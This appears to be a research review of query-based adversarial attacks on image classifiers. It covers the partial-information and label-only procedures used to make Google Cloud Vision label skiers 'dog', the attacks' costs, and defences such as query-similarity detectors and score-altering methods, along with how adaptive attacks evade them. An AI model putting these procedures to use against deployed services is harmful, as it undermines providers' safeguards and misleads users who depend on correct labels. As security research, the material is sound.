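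NES has fallen furthest behind. In untargeted attacks by Zheng and colleagues, it succeeded on only 79% of images at the loosest ℓ∞ bound, 32 of 255 brightness steps, while every other score-based attack they tested reached 100%. They also traced the paths of NES and white-box PGD on a few images and noted that PGD can succeed where NES fails, so an adversarial example evidently existed in those cases but NES did not find it in time. The images on which every query attack failed tended to lie far from the decision boundary, where the classifier's label changes in pixel space.

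Their results also suggest that Inception v3 was a difficult target for the attacks in the MIT papers. It resisted several attacks, including bandits, at least as well as ViT-B/16 and another recent network, while ResNet-50 and VGG-19 were easier to fool. In the 2019 figures, too, both NES and bandits needed the most queries on Inception v3.

The ranking changes when the attacker searches a space other than pixels. In November 2026, Chen, Cheng and colleagues ran six score-based attacks on the internal variables of a diffusion model, a program that generates images by removing noise step by step. They used it to redraw each photograph so that the classifier would mislabel it. With at most 720 queries per image, NES cut the average accuracy of eleven classifiers to 12.6%, bandits to 16.7% and Square Attack to 24.1%. A simple relative of NES that uses one-sided differences did best, at 12.1%.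 The researchers observe that attacks that change all the internal variables at once did better than attacks that change a few. It may also matter that the similarity between neighbouring pixels need not carry over to these variables. They set no limit on how far the pixels could change, so their results don't show how the attacks would perform within a fixed ε.

### Surrogates as a source of priors

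The best score-based attacks in *BlackboxBench* use the gradient of a surrogate model as a prior. The attacker can compute this gradient without querying the target. The 2019 paper does not test this prior. Zheng and colleagues rank an attack called MCG first overall for both targeted and untargeted attacks, with PRGF close behind.

PRGF (prior-guided random gradient-free) tests the direction of the surrogate's gradient in addition to random directions. Even a poor surrogate can help, since one direction that leans slightly towards the true gradient can be as useful as thousands of random ones. A pure surrogate attack fails if the surrogate differs too much from the target, but an attacker who uses queries to measure the slope along the surrogate's gradient and finds it close to zero can fall back on random directions. MCG goes further by exploiting similarities between the perturbations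 that fool different networks and between those that work on different images.

In Zheng and colleagues' tests, these two attacks and two others that use surrogates reached high success rates with fewer queries than the rest and did better at every perturbation size. The advantage depends on having a suitable surrogate, which is easy to find when the target is a standard ImageNet network, because many others trained on the same photographs and labels are free to download. A company's private classifier may have different labels and training data, and Liu and colleagues' targeted surrogate attacks on one, Clarifai's, mostly failed.

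There is also evidence that some published results for surrogate attacks are too favourable. *TransferBench*, a benchmark from NeurIPS 2025, examines attacks that build an adversarial example on several surrogates and refine it with a few queries to the target. It concludes that earlier tests were "systematically biased" towards optimistic conditions, because they had not considered how the choice of surrogates affects the result, how the attacks perform against robust targets, or whether the queries to the target were necessary. The criticism applies most directly to attacks that make very few queries. PRGF relies more on the target's answers, but its lead over Square Attack could also shrink if the attacker had only poorly matched surrogates.

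## When the service hides its scores: Google Cloud Vision and defences

NES and the bandit attack need the label score that the attacker wants to raise or lower. Google Cloud Vision returns scores for at most ten labels, and "dog" is not one of them for a photograph of skiers. Ilyas and colleagues therefore started the attack from a photograph of a dog.

### The partial-information attack

Google's service already labels the dog photograph "dog", so it returns a "dog" score that NES can work on. The attacker then turns the dog photograph into the skier photograph little by little, checking at each step that "dog" is still among the returned labels. The 2018 procedure has four steps:

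1. Clip the dog photograph so that no value differs from the skier photograph by more than 0.5, which is half the full range.
2. Use 50 NES queries to estimate how to raise the "dog" score, and move the image a step in that direction while staying inside the current bound.
3. Query the new image. If "dog" has dropped off the list, go back and try a smaller step.
4. If "dog" is still on the list, tighten the bound by 0.001 and return to step 2. If even the smallest step loses the label, loosen the bound a little and tighten it more slowly from then on.

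The attack ends when the bound has shrunk to ε and "dog" is the top label. (Step 2 corrects a sign in the published pseudocode, which would lower the "dog" score.)

In the hardest version, which Ilyas and colleagues tested on Inception v3, the attacker sees only the top label and its score. With ε = 0.05, the attack produced the chosen label on 93.6% of 1,000 images, with a median of 49,624 queries, about four times as many as when the attacker sees every score. Much of the increase comes from moving gradually from one photograph to the other. Tightening the bound from 0.5 to 0.05 in steps of 0.001 takes at least 450 rounds, or 22,500 NES queries, even if the chosen label never drops off the list.

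Seeing more labels may not help the attacker much. In the 2017 preprint, Ilyas and colleagues gave the attacker the top ten scores, and the success rate was 95.5%, only two points higher. But the two versions of the paper may differ in other ways.

### The label-only attack

Without scores, the attacker needs a number that rises as the image becomes more dog-like. Ilyas and colleagues used the label's resistance to noise. The attacker makes 50 copies of the image, adds different faint random noise to each, and queries them all. If 40 of the 50 copies are labelled "dog", the image gets a proxy score of 0.8. If the service returns a ranked list, a copy counts for more when "dog" ranks higher on it. The attacker then runs the partial-information attack with this proxy in place of the missing score.

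The noise changes each value by at most 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step, so the proxy is useful only when the image is close to losing its label. When the image is further away, the classifier labels all 50 copies "dog" and the estimated gradient is zero. The partial-information procedure helps because each time it tightens the bound, it moves the image towards the skiers and so towards the point where the label changes.

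With only the top label visible, the attack succeeded on 90% of images, with a median of 2.7 million queries. Ilyas and colleagues tested it on only 100 images, so the true success rate could easily be six points higher or lower.

The median query count is about 54 times that of the partial-information attack, and nearly all of the increase comes from the proxy. Each NES query now requires 50 label queries, so a round takes 2,500 queries instead of 50. Dividing each median by the queries per round gives roughly 1,000 rounds for both attacks.

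### What the attacks would cost

The costs in the table assume that each of the three attacks pays $2.40 per 1,000 queries, the Clarifai price in the 2018 paper. Services also limit how fast customers can send queries. The last column assumes 10 requests per second, which is the default limit for paying customers of Microsoft's Azure Face service, according to *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025).

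| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Images | Median queries | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | 99.2% | 1,000 | 11,550 | $28 | 19 minutes |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 1,000 | 49,624 | $119 | 83 minutes |
| Top label only | 90% | 100 | 2.7 million | $6,480 | 75 hours |

These figures are only illustrative, because the attacks ran on Inception v3, not on either company's service. The cost and time are for one typical image. On Azure's free tier, which allows 20 requests a minute, the partial-information attack would take about 41 hours and the label-only attack about 94 days.

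### The skiers and the dog

Google Cloud Vision was a harder target than Inception v3 because its list of labels was unpublished and its scores were uncalibrated. Ilyas and colleagues allowed a larger change to each pixel, ε = 0.1, which is twice their ImageNet bound and about 25 of 255 brightness steps.

The finished image still looked like the skiers, but Google's service labelled it "dog" at 91% and "dog like mammal" at 87%. It also returned "snow" at 84%, as well as "winter", "ice" and other labels that suited the real scene. The displayed list no longer included the skiing labels that the service had given the original photograph.

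This was a single demonstration, and neither the 2017 preprint nor the 2018 paper reports how many queries it took or how many other images the researchers tried. The preprint has one more example, an untargeted attack that removed the gun-related labels from a photograph of a rifle, also with ε = 0.1 and no query count. LabSix put the skier images online so that readers could check the result by submitting them to Google's public demo.

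The demonstration proves that a targeted attack on a large commercial classifier was possible in 2017. It provides little evidence of how reliable such an attack would be, although Ilyas and colleagues wrote in the preprint that it showed the method's "applicability and reliability". The 2018 paper also compares success rates of 94% and over 99% on Inception v3 with the 18% that an earlier surrogate attack achieved on Clarifai. That comparison is unfair to the surrogate attack, because Clarifai was a live service whose labels and training data the attackers did not know.

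### Later tests on live services

A year later, Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, measured a success rate on Google Cloud Vision. Their attack, SimBA, picks a random direction from a fixed set and moves the image a small step along it. If the score falls, SimBA keeps the change; otherwise it tries the opposite direction. The attack aimed to remove the top three labels that Google's service had given the original image, so the attacker always started with scores to lower.

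SimBA succeeded on 70% of 50 random images within 5,000 queries. Guo and colleagues quote Google's price as $1.50 per 1,000 queries, so each image cost at most $7.50. A label-only attack they ran for comparison reached 25% with the same number of queries. SimBA had no preset perturbation bound, and they counted the other attack as successful if its perturbation was no larger than the largest in any successful SimBA run. This is much better evidence than one photograph, but removing "camera" from a list is an easier task than adding "dog".

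More recent tests are also small. *DP-TRAE* (2025) describes a method for protecting private photographs from automatic recognition. The method builds a perturbation on a surrogate model, then refines it with a limited number of queries. It displaced the top three categories on 92% of 50 images sent to Baidu's object recognition service, and many of the images were misclassified before the queries ran out. *GreedyPixel* (2025) reports an attack on Google Cloud Vision and Amazon Rekognition that used at most 400 queries per image. The attack changed fewer than 50 pixels, with no limit on how much each could change, and lowered the correct label's score, sometimes to zero. These results are individual examples without a success rate.

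In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (January 2026) tested a new label-only attack on targets that included commercial services. They report that it outperformed earlier label-only attacks, particularly when queries were scarce. It belongs to a family of attacks that replace the missing score with the distance the image can move in a given direction before its label changes. The direction is a list of plus and minus signs, one for each value in the image. The attacker flips blocks of signs and keeps the flips that shorten the distance. Liu, Zhang and colleagues choose the starting signs from the image's frequency content, which takes no queries, and flip signs in groups that follow the resulting pattern.

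All of these later attacks are untargeted. They support the claim that an attacker can often make a commercial service stop returning the correct labels, sometimes for a few dollars. They do not show how often an attacker could make a service return a chosen label, as in the skier example.

### The missing research on top-k scores

Google Cloud Vision shows scores for only the top few labels, a setting few researchers have studied. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), surveyed 164 black-box attacks and sorted them by what the attacker knows and sees. Only one, the 2018 partial-information attack, was explicitly designed for this setting, which Suya and colleagues consider the most likely one for an attack on a deployed classifier.

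They then tried to improve on it by adapting Square Attack, the random-search method, to the same setting. In targeted attacks with at most 100,000 queries and only the top label's score visible, their version clearly beat the 2018 attack as the number of queries grew. But SignFlip, an attack that uses only the label, mostly beat both. An attacker can always ignore the score, so this result means that the attacks designed for this setting use it poorly.

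The $6,480 in the table is therefore also out of date as an estimate of what hiding the scores costs an attacker. At the same price per query, SignFlip's entire allowance of 100,000 queries would cost $240.

The gap is easy to overlook because "top-k" has two meanings. In *GSBA$^K$*, Reza, Jin and colleagues (2025) present a "top-K" attack and mention Google Cloud Vision as a reason for studying the problem. Their attack replaces the top K labels instead of only the first, but it requires the probabilities of all the labels, which Google's service does not return.

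Suya and colleagues also criticize how researchers compare attacks. Some papers claim to beat an older attack after giving it less information than their own attack had. When Suya and colleagues gave one of these older attacks the same surrogate models as its newer rival, the rival's claimed advantage disappeared. They also found almost no work on attackers who have plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's training data, which is probably the usual position of someone attacking a private service.

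### Detecting runs of similar queries

A provider can look for attacks in the queries it receives. NES sends 50 almost identical images per round, which few ordinary customers would do. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual design of a detector. The provider stores a compact fingerprint of each query, compares every new query with the stored ones, and rejects the query or bans the account if the match is too close. Because attackers can open many accounts, some detectors, such as Blacklight, compare queries across all users.

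The evidence on how well such defences work comes from laboratory tests in which researchers defend and attack their own copies of public networks. Feng and colleagues found that the leading detectors of the time were highly vulnerable to attackers who adapted to them.

*Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) cites two new detectors from 2025, but attacks have also improved. Liu, Zhang and colleagues report that Blacklight detected none of their label-only attacks. Detection may still be useful if it forces attackers to use fewer queries or work more slowly. Unlike changes to the scores, it can also catch label-only attacks.

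### Changing the scores but not the label

The other approach is to return misleading scores. An attacker usually follows the margin, the gap between the correct label's score and the runner-up's. In 2022, Sizhe Chen and colleagues introduced a defence called Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), which changes the returned scores so that the margin, over parts of its range, appears to grow when it is actually shrinking. The attacker then rejects changes that would have helped. The top label stays the same, so the classifier remains as accurate for ordinary users.

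Fu and colleagues showed that AAA depends on the attacker not knowing about it. They ran Square Attack on RegNet-Y, an ImageNet network, with up to 2,500 queries per image. Without a defence, the network classified 3.1% of the images correctly after the attack. AAA raised this accuracy to 61.7%, but only to 41.5% when the attacker switched between lowering and raising the apparent margin whenever progress stalled. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, independently found the same weakness.

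Fu and colleagues' own method, Dashed Line Defense, splits the range of the margin into many short pieces. In half of them the returned margin moves in the true direction, and in the other half it moves in the opposite direction, so the attacker cannot rely on the direction it sees. The lowest accuracy on RegNet-Y under any of their four attack strategies was 66.3%. But that strategy, which sometimes accepts changes that seem to make things worse, is a weak attack, since even the undefended network kept 61.5% accuracy against it. A strategy designed to beat Dashed Line Defense might lower accuracy much further.

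Gradient Confusion, a defence that Javeri and colleagues propose, uses the network's gradients to choose false scores that keep the top label the same but make the gradient an attacker would estimate point away from the true one. Against ℓ∞ attacks limited to 1,000 queries per image, it cut the bandit attack's success rate on ResNet-50 from 87.05% to 35.65%. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, it cut Square Attack's success rate from 97.90% to 33.83%, although AAA lowered it further in that test, to 26.74%.

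Javeri and colleagues also tested two adaptive attacks on ViT-B/16, and the better one succeeded on 30.12% of images against Gradient Confusion and 40.53% against AAA. They take this as a sign of robustness, but the adaptive attacks did worse against Gradient Confusion than ordinary Square Attack did, so they were evidently poorly suited to it. One averages repeated answers to cancel out random noise, but Gradient Confusion gives the same answer every time. The other was designed to beat AAA. The tests also used a low query limit. Since the defence is meant to slow attacks down, an attacker with 10,000 queries might succeed far more often.

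The defence also makes the service worse for honest customers. On ImageNet, it changed the scores by a total of 0.58 per image on average, equivalent to moving 29 percentage points of probability from some labels to others. This would be a serious problem for a customer who acts only on scores above a certain threshold. The extra calculations also make each answer take about 15% longer.

None of these score-altering defences stops a label-only attack, which uses only the label the classifier gives each image. The defences are designed to leave that label unchanged, so every query gets the same answer with or without them. Fu and colleagues write that their defence neither helps nor harms in this case, and Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for their method, which rescales the scores at random.

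Returning false scores protects a classifier no better than returning only labels, because an attacker can ignore the scores. In 2018 that would still have been a strong deterrent, since the label-only attack needed 54 times as many queries as the partial-information attack. The protection has weakened as label-only attacks have improved.
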